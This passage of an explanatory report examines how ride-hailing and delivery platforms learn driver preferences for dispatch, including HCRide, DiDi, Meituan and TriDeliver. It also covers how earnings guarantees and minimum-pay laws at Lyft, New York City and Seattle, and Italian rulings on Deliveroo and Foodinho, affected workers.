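| Market | 4 | 5 km | Acceptable | 0 |
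| Hills | 2 | 14 km | Disliked | 14 |

Jiang and colleagues penalize a trip only if it ends in a region the driver dislikes, and the penalty depends on how far that region is from the nearest one the driver prefers. They give no bonus for trips to preferred regions, because psychological research suggests that bad experiences affect people more than good ones.

The sorting is crude, since a region 7 km from the station would count as disliked even if T had gone there 19 times, while a region 5 km away that T had never visited would count as acceptable.

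### A price on disliked trips

HCRide's objective is to keep passengers' waits short and fairly distributed. It also has to keep the total cost of disliked trips, added up over all drivers, below a limit. To do both, it combines them in one formula:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; J_r(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta) - \xi\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the dispatch rule, $J_r$ is the total reward for good service to passengers, $J_c$ is the total cost of disliked trips, and $\xi$ is the limit on that cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily each unit of cost counts against the reward.

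Suppose a passenger wants to go to the hills. Driver T is three minutes away, and driver U, who often works in the hills, is five minutes away. The cost is 14 for T and 0 for U. If we ignore everything else, each driver's score is $-\text{wait} - \lambda \times \text{cost}$, where the wait is the passenger's, in minutes. With $\lambda$ at 0, T scores −3 and U scores −5, so T gets the trip. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, T scores −3 − 0.2 × 14 = −5.8 and U still scores −5, so U gets the trip and the passenger waits two minutes longer.

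The software adjusts $\lambda$ during training, so nobody has to know the right value in advance. It raises $\lambda$ when the total cost is above the limit and lowers it when the total is below, though never below zero.

A trip also has later effects. Once T is in the hills, the next passenger at the station may wait longer, and T's next trip may end even farther from home. HCRide estimates these effects with two neural networks, one that predicts future reward from a driver's current situation and one that predicts future cost. Both learn much as DiDi's value table does, by correcting each estimate based on what happens next. A third network uses the two estimates to learn which nearby driver should get each order. Because reward and cost are separate, the software can weigh them differently when $\lambda$ changes.

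### Results in Shenzhen and New York

Jiang and colleagues tested HCRide on 1.07 million orders served by 1,200 vehicles in Shenzhen and 214,000 orders served by 800 vehicles in New York. They compared it with a simple rule that minimises passengers' total wait minute by minute, without planning ahead. They also tested several learning methods, including Lag-TRPO, an existing one that uses a multiplier to enforce a limit. The table shows how much each system reduced four measures compared with the simple rule.

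| Reduction in | HCRide, Shenzhen | Lag-TRPO, Shenzhen | HCRide, New York | Lag-TRPO, New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 5.48% | 3.78% | 7.15% | 5.24% |
| Unfairness of waits between regions | 13.39% | 8.55% | 15.11% | 10.38% |
| Unfairness of waits within regions | 16.67% | 9.77% | 19.98% | 15.42% |
| Share of trips to disliked regions | 19.52% | 12.74% | 24.41% | 15.81% |

Under the simple rule, 18.21% of trips in Shenzhen went to regions that the driver disliked. Jiang and colleagues set a limit of 15%, and HCRide brought the share down to about 14.7%. Lag-TRPO ended at about 15.9%, just above the limit.

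Passengers waited less under HCRide than under the simple rule, even though HCRide had to consider drivers' preferences. Respecting those preferences may still have added waiting time, because HCRide also plans ahead, unlike the simple rule, and this could have offset the delay. Jiang and colleagues don't report a version of HCRide without the limit, so it's unknown how much waiting time the limit added.

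The test also uses the same visit counts to train and score the system, so it shows that the software can follow its own definition of a disliked region, but not that drivers would be happier with their trips.

### Fair waits and unequal burdens

HCRide's fairness term is based on how long passengers wait and doesn't include drivers' earnings. A driver could get only trips to preferred regions and earn half as much as everyone else, and this would still count as a success under the system's objective.

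The benchmark for a fair wait in each region rises with the number of passengers and falls with the number of drivers who prefer to work there. If two neighbourhoods each have 100 passengers an hour, but 20 drivers prefer the first and only 10 prefer the second, the fair wait in the second is twice as long, other settings being equal.

The limit on disliked trips applies to the total across all drivers, so it doesn't protect any particular driver. If ten drivers each make ten trips in a day, a 15% limit allows 15 disliked trips, which could include all ten of one driver's trips.

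Flexible drivers may also get a worse deal than the figures show. Someone who has worked all over the city has hardly any disliked regions on record, so the software can send them to the hills without penalty, even if they dislike going there. The penalty is high for sending away a driver who has kept to two neighbourhoods. The simulated platform in Hong Kong similarly gave the long trips to easy-going couriers.

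A platform could give each driver a separate limit, with a separate multiplier to enforce it. In Shenzhen, this would mean adjusting 1,200 multipliers instead of one. Jiang and colleagues used totals to keep the computation manageable. A simpler option would be to limit the largest burden on any driver, which applies the max-min idea to burdens instead of income.

### Preferences measured in money

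Visit counts ignore pay, so they can't distinguish a driver who likes the airport from one who goes there because airport trips pay well. A choice model can, if it has data on jobs that workers accepted and refused at different rates of pay. Nouli, Parmentier and Schiffer (2025), in *Preference-aware compensation policies for crowdsourced on-demand services*, use a standard one, the multinomial logit model. If a worker can take one of several jobs or refuse them all, the probability of choosing job $i$ is

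$$P_i = \frac{e^{(u_i + c_i)/\mu}}{e^{u_0/\mu} + \sum_l e^{(u_l + c_l)/\mu}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the pay and $u_i$ is how attractive the job is apart from the pay. Usually $u_i$ is negative, because work takes time and effort. The value of refusing every job is $u_0$, and $\mu$ sets how much chance affects the decision.

Suppose $\mu$ is 1 and $u_0$ is 0. An airport trip pays 10 and has an attractiveness of −8, while a local trip pays 6 and has an attractiveness of −5. The driver takes the airport trip 67% of the time, the local one 24% of the time and neither 9% of the time. Apart from pay, though, the driver likes the local trip better, and would choose it as often as the airport trip if it paid 7.

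Nouli and colleagues tested the method on simulated workers from three groups with different preferences. They scored each way of setting pay by how close it brought the platform to the best result possible with perfect foresight, on a scale where 0% means nobody took any jobs.

| How the platform sets pay | Score |
|---|---|
| It knows each group's preferences exactly | 92.6% |
| It learns a separate model for each group | 89.5% |
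| It uses a formula based on distance, urgency and customer payment | 80.4% |
| It pays a fixed share of what the job brings in | 79.2% |
| It learns one model for all workers | 75.5% |

Treating all workers alike lowered the platform's performance by 14 percentage points and did worse than the two rules that ignored preferences. A platform that learns preferences badly may therefore be better off ignoring them.

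These scores measure the platform's success, much of which came at workers' expense. In a test with taxi requests from Manhattan, the simulated workers strongly preferred some areas. The learned policy gave jobs to 48% of the workers, about the same share as the simpler rules did. But it paid them on average only 3.1 more than the minimum they would accept, compared with 18.3 and 25.6 under the simpler rules. A platform that knows drivers' preferences can use them to spare drivers trips they dislike or, as with couriers E and F, to lower their pay for trips they would accept anyway.

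### DiDi's profiles of drivers

DiDi already uses learned preferences in live dispatch. *ProfiLLM* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large language model sorts drivers and passengers into groups and writes a profile of each group. A profile may include areas that the group's drivers avoid. The dispatch system uses the profiles to predict whether a driver will accept an order and whether the driver or passenger will cancel. The language model runs in advance, so it doesn't slow down matching.

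In a 14-day test in one city, the total value of trips rose by 0.47% and the completion rate by 0.33%, while cancellations before a driver had accepted fell by 0.82%. When Lyu and colleagues simply used standard language models to write the profiles, some profiles read well but made predictions up to 7.57% less accurate.

Drivers benefit if the software stops offering them trips they would refuse. But a system that predicts refusals may still offer drivers trips they would accept despite disliking them, so the drivers who can least afford to refuse gain least from the software learning their preferences.

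### Learning from routes and past deliveries

Meituan learns a narrower kind of preference, which is how couriers like to arrange their stops. A Meituan courier may carry five orders at once at lunchtime. Before the software assigns another, it has to predict which route the courier would take with the extra stops. The company first made these predictions with a hand-written formula based on distance and lateness, but couriers often took different routes from the ones it predicted (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024, *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms*).

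The company therefore turned to inverse reinforcement learning. Instead of learning how to earn a given reward, this method starts with people's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Meituan's version gives each possible route $r$ a cost $g(r)$ and assumes that couriers are more likely to take cheaper routes:

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{-g(r)}}{\sum_{r'} e^{-g(r')}}$$

The cost function is a weighted sum of features such as distance, time, complexity and the courier's habits. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the routes that couriers took.

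Suppose a courier can take a 4 km route with eight turns or a 5 km route with two, and usually takes the longer one. If the model penalizes only distance, at 1 point per kilometre, the routes' penalties are 4 and 5, and the model gives the longer route a probability of 27%. If each turn adds 0.5 points, the penalties become 8 and 6, and the probability rises to 88%. This matches the courier's usual choice better, so the software infers that the courier will ride an extra kilometre to avoid turns.

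This inference is sounder than HCRide's because couriers can usually arrange the same stops in many ways. But they don't choose which orders to deliver, so their routes can't show which jobs they would prefer.

Meituan also studied which orders experienced couriers liked to deliver together, and used the patterns to combine orders for other couriers. Liang and colleagues report that the average distance per order fell from about 2 km to 1.5 km between 2019 and 2022. Over the same period, the dispatch system reduced costs associated with payments to couriers by $0.64 million a day, or about one cent per order. These results are for the whole dispatch system, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from learning couriers' habits.

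*TriDeliver* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) makes a much bolder inference from past deliveries, labelling every parcel a courier delivered as one the courier preferred. The system, trained on a month of records from Shanghai, divides parcels among couriers, drones and taxis. For comparison, it labels a random sample of parcels the courier didn't deliver as not preferred. A neural network then learns to tell the two groups apart from details such as the detour, the pay and how many parcels the courier was already carrying.

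A courier may have delivered a parcel only because the platform assigned it, and may never have had the chance to take others. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the delivery records reflect assignment algorithms as well as couriers' experience. They adapt the learned preferences to drones, which have no preferences of their own. This makes sense if the network has learned which assignments work well. In simulations, starting from the couriers' data reduced delivery times by 5.7% and costs by 5.8%, but copying a good dispatcher could have produced the same gains.

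### What a visit can reveal

HCRide has the same problem as TriDeliver, because the dispatcher helped choose where drivers went. If platforms often send drivers to areas they don't like, as Jiang and colleagues report, the visit counts include those unwanted trips. The threshold filters out places where a driver went only a few times, but not places where the platform sent them every day.

Suppose the platform offered T 80 trips to the station and two to the hills, and T accepted 60 of the station trips and both hill trips. The visit counts suggest that T prefers the station, but the acceptance rates, 75% for the station and 100% for the hills, suggest that T likes the hills at least as much. Two offers are too few to tell, however.

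Once HCRide is running, it can also reinforce the mistake. The software classes the hills as disliked and sends T there less often, and the drop in visits then seems to confirm that T dislikes them. If the station area pays badly, this error about T's preferences may lower T's earnings for months.

Acceptances are better evidence than visits, but they show only that a driver preferred the job to the alternatives at that moment. Suppose a driver normally wants at least 12 for a trip, and the platform offers 10. The driver expects refusing to cost 3 in lost offers later, so they accept, because taking 2 less than they want is better than losing 3. An analyst whose choice model omits this penalty will conclude that 10 was enough.

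Sometimes workers can't refuse orders at all. When orders surged during the COVID-19 pandemic, Meituan stopped allowing what it called "irresponsible refusals". The deliveries couriers made under that rule are therefore weak evidence of what they liked.

Generous offers can hide preferences too. In the simulation by Nouli and colleagues, the training offers had to be high enough to attract workers from all three groups. Workers in the least demanding group accepted offers far above their minimum, so the software had little information about that minimum. Its errors for this group were four to six times as large as for the other two.

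Workers may freely choose a zone without strongly preferring it. Most of the Indian couriers whom Singh and colleagues interviewed were willing to switch between zones near home, though their records would make them seem strongly attached to the zones they had chosen.

The best evidence of where drivers prefer to work would come from a driver choosing between two trips at the same moment, with no penalty for either choice. Platforms rarely have such data. *ALIGN-HOLD* (2026), which describes a system that controls the timing of matches at DiDi, notes that direct comparisons under the same conditions are unavailable. The system has to construct comparisons from related orders and drivers, which makes them unreliable.

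Meituan comes closer to learning couriers' preferences when it proposes moving an order from one courier to another. Both couriers can say no, and the overall refusal rate is 30%. But only about 1% of orders change couriers this way, and the proposals are about single orders rather than where couriers want to work. A platform could also randomly vary which trips it offers, look at where drivers go when they have no passenger, or ask drivers where they prefer to work.

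Visit counts still show which areas drivers know, because drivers who often work in an area learn its streets and parking spots whether or not they like it. A platform can do little harm by using them to avoid sending drivers to unfamiliar places, as long as drivers can correct the counts. They are much weaker evidence of why one driver earns less than another.

### When a preference justifies a pay gap

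Suppose driver W takes trips all over the city and earns 18 an hour. Driver V works the same hours but earns 12, because V likes the quiet suburb near home and turns down most trips that leave it. V gets the same offers as W, sees the pay in advance and loses nothing by refusing. To equalise their hourly income, the platform would have to move good trips from W to V, so W would earn less because V prefers a quieter day. The gap seems fair, since V could close it at any time by accepting more trips.

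Driver Z also keeps to the suburb and earns 12 an hour. Passengers in the centre threatened her twice at night, and the platform did nothing. She refuses trips there because she is afraid, but would gladly take them if the platform checked passengers' identities. Her preference is as real as V's, but it depends on a danger that the platform could reduce, so it would be unfair to tell her that she earns less by choice.

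Drivers V and Z may have identical records. Both drivers' income gaps would be unfair under a rule requiring equal income per active hour, but neither would be under a rule requiring only equal offers. To distinguish the two cases, the platform has to know why each driver refuses offers and what each would do if conditions changed, which past choices alone can't show.

Records of offers can at least rule out some bad excuses for unequal earnings. Suppose W gets offers worth 20 an hour and accepts 18, while another driver gets offers worth 13 and accepts 12. The second driver refused less than W did, so the gap of 6 comes from the offers and not from the second driver being choosy.

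This check stops working once a platform tailors its offers to what it has learned. If the software no longer sends V trips to the centre, V's low income looks like the result of poor offers, and nobody can tell whether V would still refuse better ones. V's preferences may also have changed since then. The platform could address both problems by ignoring learned preferences in, say, one offer in twenty and letting drivers refuse those offers without penalty. Passengers would sometimes wait a little longer for a driver to accept, but V would get regular chances to earn more.

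## Earnings guarantees at Lyft and in New York City

An earnings guarantee sets a minimum for drivers' pay, and a platform can apply it without knowing why a driver earns little. Regular chances at better trips would help a driver like V but wouldn't guarantee anyone a minimum. Lyft voluntarily introduced an earnings guarantee in February 2024. New York City has required minimum pay from ride-hailing companies since 2019 and has enforced a separate minimum for delivery apps since December 2023. Seattle added a minimum for each delivery job in January 2024. The platforms' responses depended largely on whether the minimum was set as a share of the fare, per hour or per job.

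### Lyft's 70% guarantee

Lyft promised drivers at least 70% of what their riders pay each week, after government fees and other third-party charges. If riders paid $1,000 after these charges and the driver got $660, Lyft would add $40. It also began showing drivers what the passenger paid for each ride and how much Lyft kept.

The guarantee limits the share of rider payments that Lyft keeps but doesn't set a minimum income. A driver whose riders pay $500 over a 40-hour week is entitled to $350, or $8.75 an hour.

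Lyft introduced the guarantee in its major markets and extended it to the rest of the United States three months later. In *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, Li, Liu and Sundararajan used this delay to estimate the guarantee's effects. Lyft gave them data on about 47 million rides in Los Angeles, which got the guarantee early, and two neighbouring markets, which got it later. Drivers came under the new terms once they had ended a trip in Los Angeles, and kept them wherever they drove afterwards. Because drivers came under the terms in different weeks, the researchers could compare them with similar drivers who hadn't yet done so, as in Kala's study of Uber.

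Drivers who went to Los Angeles might have been planning to work more anyway, so the study makes four comparisons. The percentages below come from its published coefficients.

| Comparison | Drivers | Hours | Utilisation | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers in or near Los Angeles | 55,219 | +33% | +11.9 points | +75% |
| Drivers just inside and just outside the boundary | 9,040 | +19% | +6.7 points | +35% |
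| The same drivers a year earlier | 5,055 | +22% | +11.3 points | +67% |
| The same drivers a year earlier, Los Angeles only | 1,335 | +9% | +3.9 points | +18% |

The estimates in the first row are probably too high. Drivers joined the guarantee group only by completing a trip, so drivers who had stopped driving stayed in the comparison group and made the guarantee look more effective.

The gains in hourly earnings and utilisation are also less certain than the gain in hours. The study counts time only from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger, so it leaves out time spent waiting for a trip. It also counts a week without trips as a week with zero hourly earnings and zero utilisation. A driver who makes $30 an hour but works only every other week therefore averages $15 in the data. If they start working every week, their average doubles even though their hourly pay hasn't changed.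 Drivers working in more weeks could explain most of the reported gains.

Drivers who had received less than 70% of fares in at least one earlier week increased their hours by 42%. Those who had always received more than 70% increased theirs by 31%, although the guarantee would have added nothing to their past pay. Li and colleagues conclude that the clearer statements had an effect separate from the guarantee's. The comparison groups drivers by their share of fares, so low-income drivers could be in either group.

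Some drivers also seem to have used the new information strategically. The share of their trips that started in busy areas rose by 17%, and the share in peak hours by 7%. They cancelled slightly more often, and their passengers waited about 2% longer, which may mean that drivers became choosier. But waits didn't rise in the comparison limited to Los Angeles, so the evidence for this is weak.

Drivers may have shifted some of the extra hours from other apps. In preliminary results, drivers who also worked for competitors responded more strongly. If every platform offered the same guarantee, Lyft would lose that part of the gain.

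### Why idle drivers cost money in New York

New York's minimum for ride-hailing drivers pays for waiting time indirectly, by raising the pay for each trip. Before the city introduced it, 85% of drivers at the large companies earned less than the equivalent of the minimum wage, according to a presentation by the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025), which regulates the industry. The original formula was

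$$\text{minimum pay} = \frac{\text{miles} \times \text{rate per mile} + \text{minutes} \times \text{rate per minute}}{U}$$

Here $U$ is utilisation, the share of logged-in time that all drivers together spend with passengers. In an example from the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), drivers are logged in for two million hours and have passengers for one million. Utilisation is 50%, so a trip worth $20 by time and distance pays $20 ÷ 0.5 = $40.

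Suppose drivers are logged in for 200 hours and spend 100 of them with passengers, at a rate of $20 an hour before the adjustment. Utilisation is 50%, so the adjusted rate is $40 and the platforms pay 100 × $40 = $4,000. Now more drivers log in and add 50 hours of waiting, but no more passengers want rides. Utilisation falls to 40%, the adjusted rate rises to $50, and the platforms pay $5,000, which is $20 more for each extra hour of waiting.

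In practice, the city used a utilisation rate of 58% as long as the previous year's actual rate had been at least 53%. If the actual rate fell below 53%, the city used that lower rate in the formula for the next year. The $20 trip paid $34.48 when actual utilisation was 53%, but would have paid $37.81 at 52.9%. A drop of 0.1 percentage points could therefore raise minimum pay by almost 10% for a year, which gave the companies a strong reason to keep utilisation at or just above 53%.

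### Lockouts and the new rules

Uber and Lyft responded, at least in 2019 and 2024, by locking drivers out of their apps when there were too few passengers. Some drivers lost access in the middle of a shift. The taxi commissioner, David Do, testified in March 2025 that the lockouts were mainly meant to artificially inflate the utilisation rate (citymeetings.nyc, *Driver lockouts and proposed rule changes*, 2025).

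The city had expected the companies to raise utilisation by taking on fewer new drivers. Instead, they kept recruiting and then restricted existing drivers' access to the apps, though many had bought or rented a car for the job. Lockouts could also spread between the companies, because drivers shut out of one app would log in to the other and lower utilisation there.

An Uber spokesperson blamed the pay formula, saying that tying pay to utilisation had created perverse incentives, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. By then, Uber had stopped taking on new drivers in New York City and put applicants on a waiting list.

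The city changed the rules in 2025. It no longer recalculates utilisation automatically, and instead uses fixed rates, dividing the time part of the formula by 53.3% and the distance part by 68.5%. These rates come from the latest 12 months without lockouts. A company must give drivers 72 hours' notice before restricting them on a given day. Once a driver logs in, the company must keep the app open to them for 16 hours, with exceptions such as misconduct or excessive refusals. Each violation carries a $500 fine.

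Separating time and distance raised minimum pay for some trips and lowered it for others. In August 2025, the minimum fell from $1.414 to $1.241 per mile and rose from $0.605 to $0.659 per minute, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates*. For a 30-minute trip, the minimum rose from $28.76 to about $29.08 if the trip covered 7.5 miles, but fell from $46.43 to $44.59 if it covered 20 miles. Several drivers objected to the lower rate per mile in comments on the Commission's *Driver minimum pay rule amendment*. Since March 2026, the rates have been $1.283 per mile and $0.681 per minute, according to the Commission's *Industry Notice #26-03* (2026), so the 7.5-mile trip now pays at least $30.05.

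The fixed rates remove the immediate reason for lockouts, but they also remove the penalty for having too many drivers. With utilisation fixed at 53.3%, the platforms in the example pay about $3,752 whether drivers are logged in for 200 hours or 250, so average pay per logged-in hour falls from $18.76 to $15.01 at the higher total. The city can lower the rates if drivers' waiting time grows, but only by changing the rules again. It also restricts new vehicle licences, which makes it harder for driver numbers to grow.

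In budget testimony, the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026) reported that full-time drivers earned a median of about $61 an hour before taxes and expenses, up from $46 in 2019. It credited the pay rules for the increase, but prices also rose over those years. Trips increased by 1.7% in 2025, although Lyft had warned that higher pay could raise fares and reduce demand.

### A minimum for delivery workers

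New York's delivery minimum counts waiting time more directly. In January 2026 it was $21.44 an hour before tips, with an increase due each April, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Delivery Services Industry*. Apps can meet it in two ways:

- Under the standard method, an app pays each worker at least the minimum for time on trips. Its total pay to all workers must also cover the minimum for all their time, including waiting.
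- Under the alternative method, it pays only for time on trips, but at the minimum divided by 0.6. It can generally use this method only when utilisation is at least 53%.

The city's rules, as published by American Legal Publishing, give an example with a minimum of $19.34 an hour and 100,000 logged-in hours, 55,000 of them on trips. The standard method costs the app $1,934,000, and the alternative costs about $1,773,000. An app saves money by using the alternative when utilisation is between 53% and 60%.

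Neither method guarantees each worker the minimum for every logged-in hour. In the example, worker A spends 30 hours on trips and must get at least $580.20. The company must pay for waiting time overall, but can choose which workers get that money. If A also waited 20 hours and got none of the waiting-time money, A could earn as little as $11.60 per logged-in hour.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption* (2025) compares an average week before enforcement began with an average week after. The utilisation figures below are calculated from the hours it reports.

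| Weekly average | July–September 2023 | April–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who took at least one trip | 75,865 | 71,404 |
| Workers who logged in but took none | 31,066 | 2,446 |
| Hours on trips | 814,692 | 1,026,401 |
| Hours waiting | 1,050,727 | 260,349 |
| Utilisation | 44% | 80% |
| Pay per logged-in hour | $5.05 | $21.04 |
| Tips per logged-in hour | $5.43 | $2.99 |
| Deliveries | 2.63 million | 3.27 million |
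| Customer fees per delivery | $4.92 | $6.98 |

Total earnings per logged-in hour, including tips, rose by 129%. Earnings per hour on trips rose by only 26%, from $24.00 to $30.12, so most of the gain per logged-in hour came from less time spent waiting.

The number of people who logged in without taking a trip fell by 92%, as one would expect if apps let fewer people in at a time. In Streetsblog NYC's *Delivery worker minimum wage brings order to industry data shows* (2024), workers said that full-time work now paid more, but that some couldn't reach the minimum because of confusing scheduling rules. An Uber spokesperson called the law a "job killer" because there were 12,000 fewer delivery workers. In the later figures, the number who took trips fell by only about 4,500, and some of that drop may come from fewer people using several apps in the same week. Deliveries rose by 24%, though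 they might have grown more without the fee increases.

Uber Eats and DoorDash also responded by making it harder to tip, moving the option to a screen that appeared after delivery in the week enforcement began. Since January 2026, the city has required apps to offer a tip at or before checkout. Average tips rose from $1.18 per delivery in the four weeks before this change to $2.29 in the four weeks after, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers’ tips* (2026), though they remained below the November 2023 average of $3.66. The department found that the requirement had no visible effect on orders.

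The minimum has covered grocery apps such as Instacart and Shipt since January 2026. Some of their workers opposed this because they feared losing the freedom to log in whenever they liked. In September 2026, the city announced a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over underpayment and late payment (Peterson, 2026, *New York protects gig workers. California does not*). The city plans to set new minimum pay rules for all contracted delivery workers in 2027.

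### Higher pay per job in Seattle

Seattle sets a minimum for each job but does not require pay for the time between jobs. At first, apps had to pay $0.44 per minute plus $0.74 per mile, or $5 if that was higher. A 20-minute, 3-mile delivery therefore paid at least $11.02 before tips.

An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, followed couriers in Washington State for about six months before and after the law took effect. Their data came from Gridwise, an app that tracks drivers' earnings across platforms and probably covers about a tenth of drivers. They compared active couriers who had worked in Seattle with active couriers elsewhere in the state.

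Base pay for Seattle couriers rose by $4.09 per delivery, from an average of $4.88. Tips fell by $1.51, partly because Uber Eats and Instacart stopped letting customers tip at checkout. With other payments included, couriers earned $3.56 more per delivery. But they made about 26% fewer deliveries a month, and after the first month their monthly earnings were no higher than they would have been without the law.

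Couriers don't seem to have worked less for the same money. The study found no clear drop in hours, although its estimates are imprecise. On the apps with detailed records, waits between deliveries grew by about five minutes, and couriers travelled farther to the next pickup.

An and colleagues think newcomers are an important part of the explanation. Suppose couriers earn $10 per delivery and make two deliveries an hour, earning $20. If pay rises to $14 per delivery, they earn $28 an hour at first. If anyone can join, the higher pay attracts newcomers until each courier makes only 1.43 deliveries an hour and earns $20 again. Within three months of Seattle's law taking effect, couriers who had joined since then were making most of the deliveries in the data. Higher customer fees, such as the $4.99 charge DoorDash added, probably reduced orders too.

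The city's own figures look more positive. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Research* uses complete records from the five largest companies for the law's first 18 months. Completed offers grew by 3.2% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, and base pay per hour online, after expenses, rose from $15.29 to $16.29. An outside estimate for the period before the law was as low as $3.17. Comparing base pay alone would overstate the gain, however, because tips were up to 48.8% of earnings before the law and about 14% under it.

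Both studies could be right. The city has no company records from before the law, so the growth it reports could have followed an initial fall. The Gridwise study has a better comparison group but covers fewer couriers and ends in July 2024, so it can't show whether their earnings recovered later.

### Three ways to set a floor

Suppose customers pay $1,000 for 50 deliveries in one hour, and 40 couriers are logged in. A city or platform could set the pay floor at $12 per delivery, $15 per logged-in hour or 60% of what customers pay. Under each rule, the couriers together get $600, an average of $15 each. The table shows how average pay changes if ten more couriers log in, or if the platform cuts its prices by 20% and the number of deliveries stays the same.

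| Floor | Ten more couriers | Prices cut by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $12 per delivery | $12 an hour | $15 an hour |
| $15 per logged-in hour | $15 an hour, at an extra cost of $150 | $15 an hour |
| 60% of customer payments | $12 an hour | $12 an hour |

A minimum payment per delivery does not stop the platform from letting more couriers share the same work, as seems to have happened in Seattle. An hourly minimum gives the platform a reason to limit log-ins, as in Nair and colleagues' simulation. A guaranteed share of the fare protects workers from the platform taking a larger cut, but not from lower prices or longer waits, and none of the three guarantees protects tips.

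Platforms argue that legal minimums raise prices and reduce jobs or flexibility for workers. In the first weeks of Seattle's law, DoorDash reported 30,000 fewer orders and Uber Eats a 30% drop, according to an opinion piece in Reason (2025). Li and colleagues suggest that voluntary guarantees like Lyft's could replace legal minimums, because platforms could keep adjusting prices to demand. Their study can't test this, because Lyft's guarantee came on top of the minimum pay rate that California's Proposition 22 had already set for app-based drivers.

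Workers and their allies reply that companies chose many of the harmful responses. New York's comptroller at the time, Brad Lander, said the apps had "consistently tried to maneuver around paying workers" (NYC Comptroller (2025)). New York's apps could bring back tips at checkout without a visible loss of orders, which supports this argument. In Seattle, active couriers' monthly base earnings rose, but a fall in tips cancelled the gain. Keeping tips at checkout might have left them better off, though higher earnings would have attracted more newcomers.

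An hourly minimum also helps workers who can still log in regularly the most, while a minimum per job keeps the work open to people who deliver only occasionally. In Seattle, occasional couriers got about the same pay increase per delivery as active ones, and the number of deliveries they made did not clearly drop. Their monthly earnings rose by roughly 30% from only about $62, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no gain.

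## Legal duties on automated assignment

Minimum pay rules don't cover how a platform's software assigns shifts and orders, but other laws do. Two early tests of these laws came from Italy, where a court examined how Deliveroo ranked riders for shifts, and the data protection authority twice investigated how Glovo's Italian company scored riders and assigned orders.

### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

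Deliveroo's riders in Italy used to book their work sessions in advance. IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* explains that an algorithm scored each rider on reliability and participation, and the riders with the highest scores chose first. Riders who failed to cancel a session at least 24 hours ahead lost points, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy*.

Three trade unions took Deliveroo to court in December 2019. A year later, the Court of Bologna ruled that the company's booking system, which ranked riders, was discriminatory because it treated sickness, emergencies and strikes like any other absence. The court ordered Deliveroo to change the algorithm, publicise the decision and pay €50,000 in damages, according to *Italy*, a summary by the IOE, an international employers' organisation. Lomas's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking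 algorithm* reports Deliveroo's reply that it no longer used the system, which it had dropped two months before the ruling.

The court objected to how Deliveroo counted absences, not to the ranking of riders itself. Suppose reliability is the share of booked sessions that a rider attends. Two riders each book ten sessions and miss two, one because she had flu and the other because he overslept. Both score 80%. If Deliveroo leaves out the sick days, the first rider has attended eight sessions out of eight and scores 100%. She moves up the queue, but there are no more sessions than before, so other riders move down. Illness no longer lowers a rider's score, but the work is shared as unequally as before.

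The same reasoning would apply to only part of what Platform X does. Its drivers lose priority if they are ill for two weeks, which resembles the fault in Deliveroo's score. But most of the earnings gap on Platform X comes from drivers choosing to work fewer or different hours, which the Bologna ruling doesn't protect.

### Foodinho's excellence score

Foodinho, which runs Glovo's deliveries in Italy, used two automated systems. One gave riders with higher "excellence" scores priority in booking time slots, and if they filled a slot, riders with lower scores couldn't work in it. According to Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms*, the score depended mostly on delivery rates and on feedback from customers and businesses, with negative feedback counting more than positive. The other system, Jarvis, assigned orders using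 data such as riders' GPS positions, pickup and delivery addresses, and vehicle type.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ruled on both systems in June 2021. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allowed Foodinho to automate these decisions because it needed them to carry out its contracts with riders, but required it to let riders request human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. The Garante's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* lists the lack of these safeguards among many breaches. The authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million and ordered it to add the safeguards, check regularly that its algorithms' results were fair and accurate, and prevent discriminatory use of customer feedback. Euronews (2021) reported that Foodinho had 19,000 riders at the time and was given 150 days to make the changes.

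The Garante investigated again after a rider died in a road accident during a delivery in Florence in October 2022 and Foodinho's system sent a deactivation message to his account. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) lists the four parts the score had by then and their weights in Florence.

| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 45% |
| Customer ratings | 33% |
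| Time worked in high-demand slots | 17% |
| Booked slots missed without cancelling | 5% |

The score covered the last 28 days on which a rider used the platform. These didn't have to be consecutive, so two weeks of illness would hurt a rider less than on Platform X. But the largest part of the score rewarded riders for orders they had already received. Foodinho rescaled each part so that the lowest-scoring rider in the city got 0 and the highest-scoring got 5.

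Suppose couriers G and H worked the same hours in a city where riders made between 0 and 100 deliveries, and differed only in that G made 50 and H made 100. G gets 2.5 points for deliveries and H gets 5. Deliveries have a weight of 45%, so H finishes 1.125 points ahead. Never missing a booked slot is worth at most 0.25 points, so G can't catch up by being punctual. H books first the next time, probably takes the busier slots, and goes further ahead.

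Foodinho argued that people did supervise the score, for example when staff added places to a time slot. The extra places let in riders with low scores, but nobody reviewed any rider's score, and the same deliveries were then spread over more riders. The Garante again found that Foodinho lacked the required safeguards. It fined the company €5 million, partly because Foodinho had made no significant changes since the first order, which it was still challenging in court. Among other measures, the Garante ordered Foodinho to train staff and let them override the algorithm.

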